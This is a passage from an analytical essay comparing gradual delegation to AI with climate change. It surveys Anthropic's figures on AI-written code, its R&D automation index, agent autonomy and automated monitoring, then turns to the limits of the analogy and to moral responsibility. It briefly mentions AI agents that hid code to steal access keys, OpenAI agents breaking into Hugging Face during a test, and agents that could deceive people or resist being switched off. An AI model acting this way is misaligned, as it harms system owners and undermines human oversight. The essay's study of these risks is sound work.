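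Adoption is the easiest of the four to survey and the least informative about control. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. In that survey, a firm that edits its emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that lets AI set its prices. The consultancy McKinsey asks firms about their use of agents, which is closer to delegation. *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 per cent, so many of these projects may still be small.

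Interviews give more detail, though from fewer firms. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarizes a report for which Anthropic questioned 58 of its business customers. Employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of the firms. About two thirds had hired less because of AI, and ten had hired more. Five firms said they had dismissed employees who refused to use AI, so workers don't always choose for themselves whether to delegate their work to it.

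### Who writes the code?

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to the company's code, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

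The newer figure comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be one line or a large batch of changes. It also doesn't give the share of code that was used without human changes. Anthropic acknowledges that no third party has verified some of its operating figures, and a high number helps advertise its programming tools.

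Even an exact figure for the share of code written by AI would not show who was in control. Claude could write all of Anthropic's code while engineers decided what the code should do. Their control depends on how closely they direct and check the work, and there is now far more to check. In the three months to September 2026, each engineer contributed on average over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer had to read all her own contributions and tripled the time she spent reading them, she would still have only about a fifteenth as much time for each line as before. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

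Anthropic is also very unusual, and even in software, most organizations may be far behind it. By mid-2026 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5 per cent of public contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to The Next Web. Other agents add to that, and Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

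*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counted working hours instead of code. By August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees built tools in response to keep track of the agents, so they now probably supervise much of the work through summaries and spot checks.

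The six-to-one ratio may exaggerate how much work the agents do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents work for only 1.2 of them. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for people causes about 80 per cent of delays, which could amount to much less time. In both accounts, agents regularly stop to wait for a person.

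### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

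Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI did each task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. The scale is also new. Epoch AI rated over sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 using its own judgment, and called its list of tasks a "best first attempt".

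The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may also make the change look more sudden than it was, because the figure counts only tasks that have passed a threshold. Suppose each task had an automation score out of 100, and AI counted as leading a task once the score reached 70. If a quarter of the tasks moved from 65 to 75 and the rest stayed at their existing scores below 70, the share of tasks led by AI would rise from zero to 25 per cent, but the average score would rise by only 2.5 points.

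In the one outside check so far, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff said their research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the tasks, as long as people still lead the most important ones.

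METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. These figures describe the speed of research, which could double even if people still made every important decision. Readers can't easily check them, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

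Asking employees is unlikely to produce a better measure. In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already cited research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

Automated systems also do much of the supervising. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These numbers don't capture all human oversight,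 because engineers also watch their own agents. But a measure that covered only the research work would miss how much of the checking people had also delegated.

### How closely do people watch their agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people outside the company use agents. It covered Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

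Anthropic timed how long Claude worked in Claude Code before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then became somewhat shorter. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects growing trust and more ambitious projects.

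METR had estimated that a Claude model of the time had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs, so it isn't directly comparable to running times. Still, Anthropic concluded that people were giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. If so, delegation could keep growing for some time even if AI stopped improving.

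Experienced users also supervised Claude differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which doesn't necessarily mean they lost control, provided they notice mistakes in time to correct them. Some of the difference may also arise because people who distrusted Claude from the start stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

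Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reported that from 14 August 2026, Anthropic would make automatic approval the default for subscribers to three of its plans, with an automated classifier approving most actions. After that date, a high rate of automatic approval would be much weaker evidence that users had come to trust the agent. The change also suggests that delegation does not happen only through countless small choices, because one company's decision about a default can loosen supervision for many people at once.

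A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions by customer-built agents, and only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest (87 per cent), probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

These averages are reassuring, but they count every action equally. If an agent edited 499 files and then permanently deleted a customer database, only 0.2 per cent of its actions would be irreversible. Nearly half the actions in the sample came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. However, Anthropic couldn't see all the checks its customers made later, so it may have underestimated human involvement.

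Claude also rated groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy, each on a scale of 1 to 10. The table lists some groups that scored high on either.

| What the agent did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responded to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
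| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

In most of these examples, people gave agents more freedom where mistakes would do less harm. One of the exceptions was a group of actions that hid code inside ordinary software to steal password-like access keys. It scored 6 for risk and 8 for autonomy, though Anthropic suspects that many such cases were safety tests.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that businesses building on its models handed over the whole task in 77 per cent of uses, compared with about half on its consumer website, Claude.ai. Anthropic found that by November, working with Claude on a task was again slightly more common on the website than handing it over, so use there had not moved steadily towards full automation. The amount of judgment people give up when they hand over a whole task also varies. Anthropic (2026) notes that building a website leaves far more to Claude than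 translating a document, where the text largely determines the answer.

### Weighing decisions instead of counting them

A crude index could combine importance, autonomy and reversibility. Give each delegated decision a weight *w* for its importance, a score *a* for the AI's autonomy and a score *r* for how easily people could take the decision back, all between 0 and 1. The amount of control handed over is then the sum of

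*w* × *a* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose a government gives AI full autonomy over ten decisions. Nine are routine, such as sorting the post and booking rooms, and the tenth is command of its army.

| | Nine routine decisions | One major decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.02 each | 0.82 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total score | 0.018 | 0.656 |

A plain count would put nine times as much delegation in the routine column, but the major decision scores 36 times as high.

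The result depends heavily on numbers nobody knows. If one expert rated the reversibility of the major decision at 0.2 and another rated it at 0.7, the decision's score would be 0.656 for the first and 0.246 for the second. They would disagree by a factor of almost three about how much control the government had lost, even if they agreed on every fact about what the AI was doing. The weights are just as contentious, since a decision can matter because of the money or lives at stake, or because it shapes many later decisions.

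The score can also rise even if AI receives no new decisions. The routine decisions are easy to take back while the people who used to make them are still around. If those people retired and nobody trained replacements, reversibility might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and the score for the nine decisions would rise sevenfold, from 0.018 to 0.126.

Hiring figures may therefore be more useful than they seem. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that junior staff have fallen from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's new technical employees since early 2025. The company is growing fast and still hires more technical staff overall, so it isn't about to run out of engineers. But if many companies shifted away from junior hires for long enough, fewer people might have the experience to take over from AI. Organizations can counter this. A law firm that Anthropic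 interviewed as a customer noticed that its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so it now has them correct those drafts with senior lawyers.

An organization could test reversibility more directly by switching off its AI systems for a day and seeing which decisions people can still make, much as hospitals practise for power cuts. The results would be better evidence than an expert's guess, though a one-day test wouldn't show whether the organization could keep working that way for a year.

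### Signs that people are losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how disempowered people are. In 2025, they thought that individual people still guided most economic activity and that automated systems made only a small share of the decisions, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations.

Their argument suggests watching labour's share of GDP, because a large and lasting fall would be a sign that the economy depended less on people. For governments, a comparable figure would be the share of tax revenue that comes from people's wages and spending. Statisticians can calculate both from existing records. But labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it might not fall until well after AI has started making important decisions. A company might let AI choose its investments and suppliers for years while paying the same staff to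 carry out the choices.

Neither figure would show whether officials could still overrule an AI system, or how many soldiers would have to cooperate before a government could use force. Government and military decisions might carry some of the largest weights in any index of delegation, but none of the corporate series above tracks them separately.

### Why nobody knows the threshold

The figures suggest that automation has risen rapidly in software and AI research, while AI has spread more slowly among ordinary firms. It is much less clear how much control has shifted to AI. People approve fewer steps and read less of what AI produces, but they still choose most of the goals, and there is little sign yet that they have lost the ability to take the work back.

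Even with a reliable index, researchers would not know what level is dangerous, because no society has yet lost control to AI gradually and so there is no past case to calibrate the index against. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure carbon dioxide in the air and estimate how much warming a given amount will cause. The dangerous level would probably also vary from place to place. In the invented model of the economy, culture and the state, the same direct loss of influence stayed limited or became total depending on how well people resisted.

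According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy does set a threshold for something related, AI that dramatically speeds up the company's progress, and the company's forecasts suggest that future models could reach it soon. Anthropic also warned that its data arrive late, so it might detect a large acceleration only after it had happened. A late warning could do even more harm with delegation, because it takes years to train people to do a job again.

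## How far does the comparison with climate change hold?

The comparison with climate change holds fairly well for delegation but poorly for racing. People burn fuel and hand work to AI for similar reasons, and in both cases the harm could come from a vast number of decisions that hardly matter individually. An AI race, by contrast, has few decision-makers, and its main danger is a sudden disaster. Even for delegation the comparison is imperfect, because climate scientists can roughly estimate the harm from a given amount of carbon dioxide, and nobody can yet do the same for a given amount of delegation.

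Bostrom also doesn't present real climate change as a Type-2b vulnerability, which weakens it as a precedent. He had to imagine several facts about the planet being different to turn it into one.

### Making global warming worse

When Bostrom wrote his paper, typical forecasts put the rise in temperature between 2000 and 2100 at 3 to 4.5°C if nobody made a serious effort to cut emissions. Bostrom describes several ways in which the problem could have been worse:

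- The climate could have been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faced a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of 3.
- Fossil fuels could have been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and people would have burned more of them.
- Clean energy could have been more expensive and harder to develop.
- The gases could have built up with little visible effect before temperatures shot up.
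- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to limit the warming, could have been impossible. He thinks a threat to civilization may require this as well as some of the other changes.

In a note, he admits a problem with the first change. During the Cambrian period, the air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly ten times today's level. If the climate were that sensitive, complex life would probably have struggled to evolve, and there would be no civilization to burn the fuel. He therefore suggests a less remote possibility involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. CFCs are also potent greenhouse gases and hardly occur in nature. Industry might have needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate might have been severe but delayed.

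AI is more like CFCs than carbon dioxide because it has no natural or historical precedent. Evidence from the distant past puts some limit on how badly we should expect the climate to react to carbon dioxide. No earlier society depended on AI, so history gives little reassurance about how much delegation a society can survive.

### Does AI share these features?

The counterpart of climate sensitivity is the amount of control people lose for a given amount of delegation. Nobody has measured it. The feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe between the economy, culture and the state would make this loss larger, and political resistance would make it smaller. Resistance might work like the forests and oceans that have absorbed 49 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary by Australia's national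 science agency of the annual Global Carbon Budget. Climate change weakens the ability of forests and oceans to absorb carbon dioxide, and a loss of influence could similarly weaken people's ability to resist.

The evidence is better that AI has a counterpart to cheap, plentiful fuel. Capable models have become much cheaper to train, and anyone can download an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones. Unlike coal, a model is not used up when it runs, and it can run in as many copies as the available computers can support. Scarce computing power and electricity still limit the use of AI, but the price of the model itself may not limit it much.

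Clean energy provides electricity without the carbon emissions. The equivalent for AI would be a way to get its benefits while people stay in control, such as having a person check its work. Human review is often slow, and it has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A factory gets the same electricity from a solar farm as from a coal plant, but a firm that keeps people in control may get slower or worse results than its rivals, and the gap could widen as AI improves.

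In the real world, clean energy has moved in the other direction. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that solar power is now cheaper than coal. CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly cut their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while still growing. In this respect, AI looks more like Bostrom's hypothetical worse planet than the real one, though good, cheap tools for supervising AI could change that.

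Delegation to AI could plausibly build up unnoticed and then cause a sudden loss, for example if hospitals relied on AI until nobody was training radiologists, but no such case has been observed. Kasirzadeh compares the way AI harms accumulate to the slow heating of a frog in a pot. She suggests estimating the dangerous thresholds from risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but leaves their values to later research.

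The AI equivalent of geoengineering would be a technical fix that removed the danger without anyone having to race or delegate less. For racing, it might be a safety method so cheap and reliable that every developer used it. For delegation, it would have to make AI systems protect everyone's interests, not only their owners'. Neither fix exists yet, but many researchers are working on AI safety. Anyone who claims that AI is a Type-2b vulnerability has to assume that such fixes will fail, arrive too late or go unused.

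### Real warming, racing and delegation

The table compares racing and delegation with climate change as it actually is.

| | Climate change | Racing | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Billions of people and firms, though three countries emit over half of fossil carbon dioxide | Five to about twenty developers | Potentially billions of people, firms and public bodies |
| Private gain | Cheap energy, transport and comfort | Revenue and a chance of winning | Lower costs, faster work and keeping up with rivals |
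| Harm per act | Tiny, and about the same for every tonne | Usually none, with some chance of disaster | Usually little or none, occasionally very large |
| Build-up | Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air | Mostly a running total of risk, though capability can also outgrow safety | Skills, alternatives and bargaining power wear away |
| Delay | Decades | Possibly none | Possibly years or decades |
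| Measurement | Good yearly figures and a usable estimate of warming per tonne | No direct measure of the risk | Partial figures for a few industries and no known threshold |
| Reversibility | Very slow | Training can stop quickly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model | Fairly easy now, harder once people lose the skills |
| Agreement among experts | Broad agreement on the cause | Wide disagreement about the size of the risk | No agreed way to define the outcome |

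Gradual delegation to AI resembles climate change in that many actors contribute to it and each gains privately from doing so. The comparison is weaker for the amount of harm each act does, and very weak for how well the problem can be measured.

For carbon dioxide, it is easy to compare one person's contribution to the harm with the total. The world will emit about 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2026, or 4.6 tonnes per person. Someone who emitted that much every year for 80 years would produce about 370 tonnes, roughly a hundred-millionth of what the world emits in one year. No one can make a similar calculation of how much a ministry adds to the harm from gradual delegation to AI when it automates its pension claims.

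Climate scientists can also express the danger as a budget. According to CSIRO, the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if it is to have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. At the current rate, that budget would last less than four years, and the budget for 2°C about 24 years. With a similar budget for delegation, a government would know how many more of its functions it could safely automate.

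Delegation to AI is easier to reverse than carbon emissions, at least for now. Most firms that rely on AI could still hire people to do the work, whereas much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries unless someone removes it. The geographer Julia Pongratz says in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) that new technologies remove as much carbon dioxide in a year as the world emits from fossil fuels in about 30 minutes. Older methods, such as planting forests, account for most of the roughly two billion tonnes that people remove each year, according to the Global Carbon Project, but even that total equals only about 19 days of fossil emissions.

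A short pause doesn't prove that a trend has turned in either case. Researchers expect fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, partly because the conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists several earlier dips, including those of 1974 and 2009, after which emissions rose again. The AI developers' pauses in 2026 also followed a shock and could be just as temporary.

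AI experts disagree far more about the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 than climate scientists do about whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet. The AI experts' estimates differ enormously, partly because they define catastrophe differently.

### Who supplies the carbon?

Although billions of people cause climate change, a few countries and companies account for much of it. China produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, the United States 13 per cent and India 8 per cent, according to CSIRO. These three countries emitted just under half of all greenhouse gases in 2025, excluding land-use emissions, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026).

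Economists sometimes measure concentration by squaring each actor's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized actors that would be just as concentrated. For national fossil emissions, this number is less than eight if the European Union is counted as one country. By this measure, emissions are about as concentrated among states as frontier AI is among developers.

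Fuel production is concentrated too. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports figures from Carbon Majors, a database that traces emissions to the companies that produce fossil fuels and cement. A year earlier, 36 companies accounted for half. The five largest in 2024, including Saudi Aramco and Coal India, are all state-controlled and accounted for 18 per cent of the total. The five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, accounted for 5.5 per cent. Twenty-two producers account for a third of all fossil emissions since the Industrial Revolution.

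These shares depend on which company or country each tonne of emissions is assigned to. Carbon Majors counts the emissions from burning a company's products as well as those from its own operations. If a French driver fills her car with Saudi petrol, her exhaust counts towards Aramco's total in the database and towards France's in the national figures, though she chose to make the journey.

There are also many smaller producers. *The 2024 Global Oil & Gas Exit List*, compiled by the German environmental group Urgewald, covers 1,769 companies that together account for 95 per cent of oil and gas production. If one large producer cut its output, prices would tend to rise, giving others a reason to pump more.

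### AI developers as fuel producers

In this comparison, AI developers resemble fuel producers, and the firms that delegate work to AI resemble the people who burn the fuel. The parallel helps show when having a few powerful actors rules out a Type-2b vulnerability.

Global warming remains Type-2b even though 32 companies supply over half of the carbon, because the buyers decide how much fuel to burn and most of the damage happens when they burn it. Similarly, delegation could be Type-2b even if almost everyone bought their AI from the same five companies. The small number of developers counts against classifying racing as Type-2b, but not against classifying delegation that way.

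In Bostrom's scenario, the planet warms by 15°C. If warming is proportional to emissions and countries keep their present shares, China's 32 per cent would cause 4.8°C of warming, more than the 3°C that Bostrom uses as his real-world figure for everyone's emissions combined. A single state might therefore be able to do enormous damage alone. But the scenario still fits Type-2b, because the rest of the world would cause about 10°C of warming without China.

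The comparison with climate change doesn't hold for AI racing. Oil does almost nothing to the climate until someone burns it, but an AI developer can cause harm before it sells anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. OpenAI's customers had helped pay for its work, but they didn't choose to run the test. An oil company in the same position would be drilling wells that each had some chance of destroying the world, and it would be natural to blame the few people who decided to drill.

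The comparison is also imperfect for delegation. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can change how they behave or withdraw them, while an oil company has no control over fuel it has already sold. Anthropic's decision to make automatic approval the default for many users is a small example of this control. Regulating a few AI developers could therefore be more effective than regulating a few oil companies. This doesn't hold for open-weight models, because users can run their own copies.

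Concentration in a few companies does not guarantee cooperation. At the COP30 climate summit in 2025, fossil fuel producers blocked a proposed roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. Inside Climate News reports that countries opposed to the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest corporate emitters. AI developers are mostly private companies, so governments may find it easier to restrain them, but a government that sees AI as a source of national power might not want to.

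### A tonne is always a tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but one delegated decision can matter far more than a million others. This makes some climate policies hard to copy. Under a carbon trading scheme, a steelworks can pay a power station to cut emissions in its place without leaving the climate worse off. Under a similar scheme for delegation, a government could automate its army and pay hotels to keep human receptionists in exchange, which would not offset the military risk.

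Carbon dioxide also can't act to increase its own concentration in the air, whereas an AI agent can copy files, deceive people or break into a computer. A sufficiently capable agent might resist being switched off. This makes AI more dangerous than a pollutant in some ways, but AI systems could also help people find flaws in other AI systems or negotiate an agreement to slow down.

Better knowledge can make existing AI safer. If researchers discover how to remove a dangerous tendency from a model, its developer can apply the fix to every copy it runs. A comparable discovery about the climate would have to make the carbon dioxide already in the air trap less heat. But a fix to an AI model might never reach open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, and it wouldn't restore skills that workers had lost.

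The two problems also develop at very different speeds. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by an average of 0.3 per cent a year over the last decade. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's AI research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. The Paris Agreement was reached in 2015, 36 years after the first World Climate Conference, and AI could change the economy several times over in a period that long. On the other hand, a few companies can stop training new models within days, whereas replacing the world's power stations and vehicles takes decades.

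### Using the analogy, and objecting to it

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* uses the comparison to encourage people. Climate policy has taken decades of meetings and hard work, with a lot of avoidable harm along the way, but it has made real progress. The example is encouraging only if people have as much time to learn from their failures with AI.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares climate change to a "soft takeoff", in which AI becomes superhuman gradually, but warns that AI may leave less room to correct mistakes. It also likens people who reject any concern about AI risk to those who deny that humans are warming the planet, and argues that others should call them out. That seems unfair given the state of the evidence. The paper says these sceptics dispute the consensus of the "AI Safety community", but people who join that community were probably already worried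 about AI.

Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that AI safety and climate change are both mainly policy problems, where progress is limited more by a lack of political will than by a lack of technical solutions. This is more convincing for climate change. A government determined to cut emissions would know what to cut and could measure its progress, but one determined to limit delegation to AI would still have to work out which decisions people most needed to keep.

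*Against most AI risk analogies* objects to such comparisons in general, arguing that they rest on shallow similarities and that people often choose them to evoke a particular image instead of looking for the closest match. Comparing many features at once reduces this danger, but someone still has to decide which features matter. Delegation looks a lot like climate change if private gain and the number of contributors matter most, but not if the ability to measure the damage does. Another objection is that the analogy could divide American voters by party over AI, as climate change already does.

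For racing, geoengineering may be a better comparison than emissions. In Schwab's *Governing the unprecedented*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from climate policy, the worry common to AI and geoengineering is that a few actors could force a change on the whole planet before anyone has agreed on rules. One country that sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could affect everyone's weather, and its neighbours might feel they had to respond. A leading AI developer's position is much more like that country's than a motorist's, and the country's situation is a Type-2a problem.

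## Who is responsible when no single actor causes the harm?

If an AI race ended in disaster, it would probably be fair to blame particular people, because a few executives and officials decide how much risk to take. If people instead lost control of their institutions through millions of ordinary decisions to rely on AI, most of the people who made those decisions would deserve little or no blame, though they might still have had a duty to help prevent the loss.

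Bostrom's definition of a Type-2b vulnerability doesn't mention blame, but blame and lawsuits are ordinary ways of making people take account of the harm they do to others. Neither requires mass surveillance or a world government, so if they worked well enough, a society might avoid the disaster without leaving the default condition. But they work badly when nobody can tell whose act did the harm.

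### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that we should look at what each person did and could have done.

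According to *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a person is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. But ignorance and compulsion do not always excuse her. An oil executive who didn't know that a drilling crew was skipping safety checks may still be to blame, because he should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip them.

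Causing a harm, being to blame for it and having to pay for it are three different things. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has caused an injury without being at fault, and the law may or may not make him pay. A drunk driver who gets home safely is at fault but has injured nobody. An AI developer that took a terrible risk and caused no harm only by luck would also be at fault.

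Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more narrowly in a 2015 book, as arising when we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any individual. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they distinguish five kinds of responsibility, each with its own version of the problem. Accountability, blame and liability concern the past. The other two concern the future: an obligation to make sure something happens, and the virtue of taking on such obligations voluntarily and with good judgment.

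Blame for a failure, the duty to explain it, and the duty to prevent the next one can fall on different people. For example, a minister may have to explain a failure that happened before she took office, and may have the strongest obligation to prevent another, even though she deserves no blame for the first.

Van de Poel and his co-authors also allow that people with no common aim can have a duty to organize. They call such people an occasional collection if we could reasonably expect them to join forces to prevent a harm. The thousands of firms adopting AI might be such a collection.

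### Bugs, scapegoats and machines that learn

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. She identified four barriers to accountability, which she and her co-authors later applied to machine learning. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, argue that all four remain and that some have grown:

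- *Many hands.* One company may train a general model, a second may adapt it to rank job applicants, and a third may use it. If it treats older applicants unfairly, the fault could lie with any of them.
- *Bugs.* Programmers have long described errors as inevitable. This is more plausible with machine learning, because even a good model makes some mistakes. If a developer expects its skin cancer detector to be right 94 per cent of the time, it can dismiss any missed cancer as one of the expected errors.
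- *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the machine for a decision that a person used to make. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- *Ownership without liability.* Software companies keep the rights to their products while using their terms of service to deny responsibility for the damage.

When many actors contribute to a harm, Cooper and colleagues treat tracing it as a technical problem that people can work on. But it can also be unclear who the victims are. If a hiring model makes more mistakes about older applicants, it isn't obvious whether the firm owes an explanation to all of them or only to those it wrongly rejected.

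The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a deeper problem, because sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. We normally hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. In one of Matthias's examples, an office elevator adjusts its own settings as it learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed since it left the factory. Nobody had enough control over the elevator to be responsible for the delay.

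Matthias's example is convincing about that particular delay, but it doesn't excuse every decision that led to it. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings. Thompson's example of the oil executive suggests a broader reply, that people can be to blame for ignoring a foreseeable kind of mistake even if they couldn't foresee the specific one. A firm that lets AI screen job applicants can be confident that it will wrongly reject someone, even though it can't know whom.

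The gap is therefore widest for new kinds of harm. A gradual loss of human control would be new, although each published warning about it makes it slightly harder for those involved to plead ignorance.

### Blame for a tiny contribution

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it is generally not wrong to make a negligible contribution to a harm. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he considers a man who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. The climate will change whether or not the man drives, and his drive alone could not change it. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

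Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that an act can sometimes cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth who joins in does cause harm. In his view, this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, while the Sunday driver does neither.

One objection, from lecture notes on *It's Not My Fault*, is that knowing about the harm should be enough to make someone responsible. If the sixth person pushed the car only for the exercise but knew someone was inside, he would still be responsible for the death. This seems right, and it matters for AI because hardly anyone who delegates work to it intends harm.

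Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks that people have a duty to press their governments to act on climate change, much as citizens should demand that the state repair a dangerous bridge but needn't fill the cracks themselves. According to the lecture notes, however, one person's letter to a politician may make no more difference than one person's drive, so his argument could excuse political inaction as well.

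The philosopher John Broome disagrees about the drive. His *Against Denialism* (2019) argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. The atmosphere is so unstable that one drive could change where typhoons form decades later, saving some people and killing others, and the driver can't know which. But extra carbon dioxide does harm on average, so the drive does expected harm. His *How much harm does each of us do?* (2021) very tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world responds weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

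Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, replies that this argument proves too much. Breathing also releases carbon dioxide, so Broome would apparently have to say that we should skip a breath whenever doing so wouldn't affect us. The obvious answer is that breathing only returns carbon that plants recently took from the air. Bakshi says that Broome can't use this answer because Broome cares only about expected harm. But if the plants take the carbon back, breathing adds almost nothing to the expected harm, so Broome probably can use it.

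His argument is harder to apply to AI for a different reason. Economists have estimated the average harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody has estimated the average harm from a decision to delegate. In the earlier hundred-firm example, the harm from one firm's decision depended on what the other firms were likely to do.

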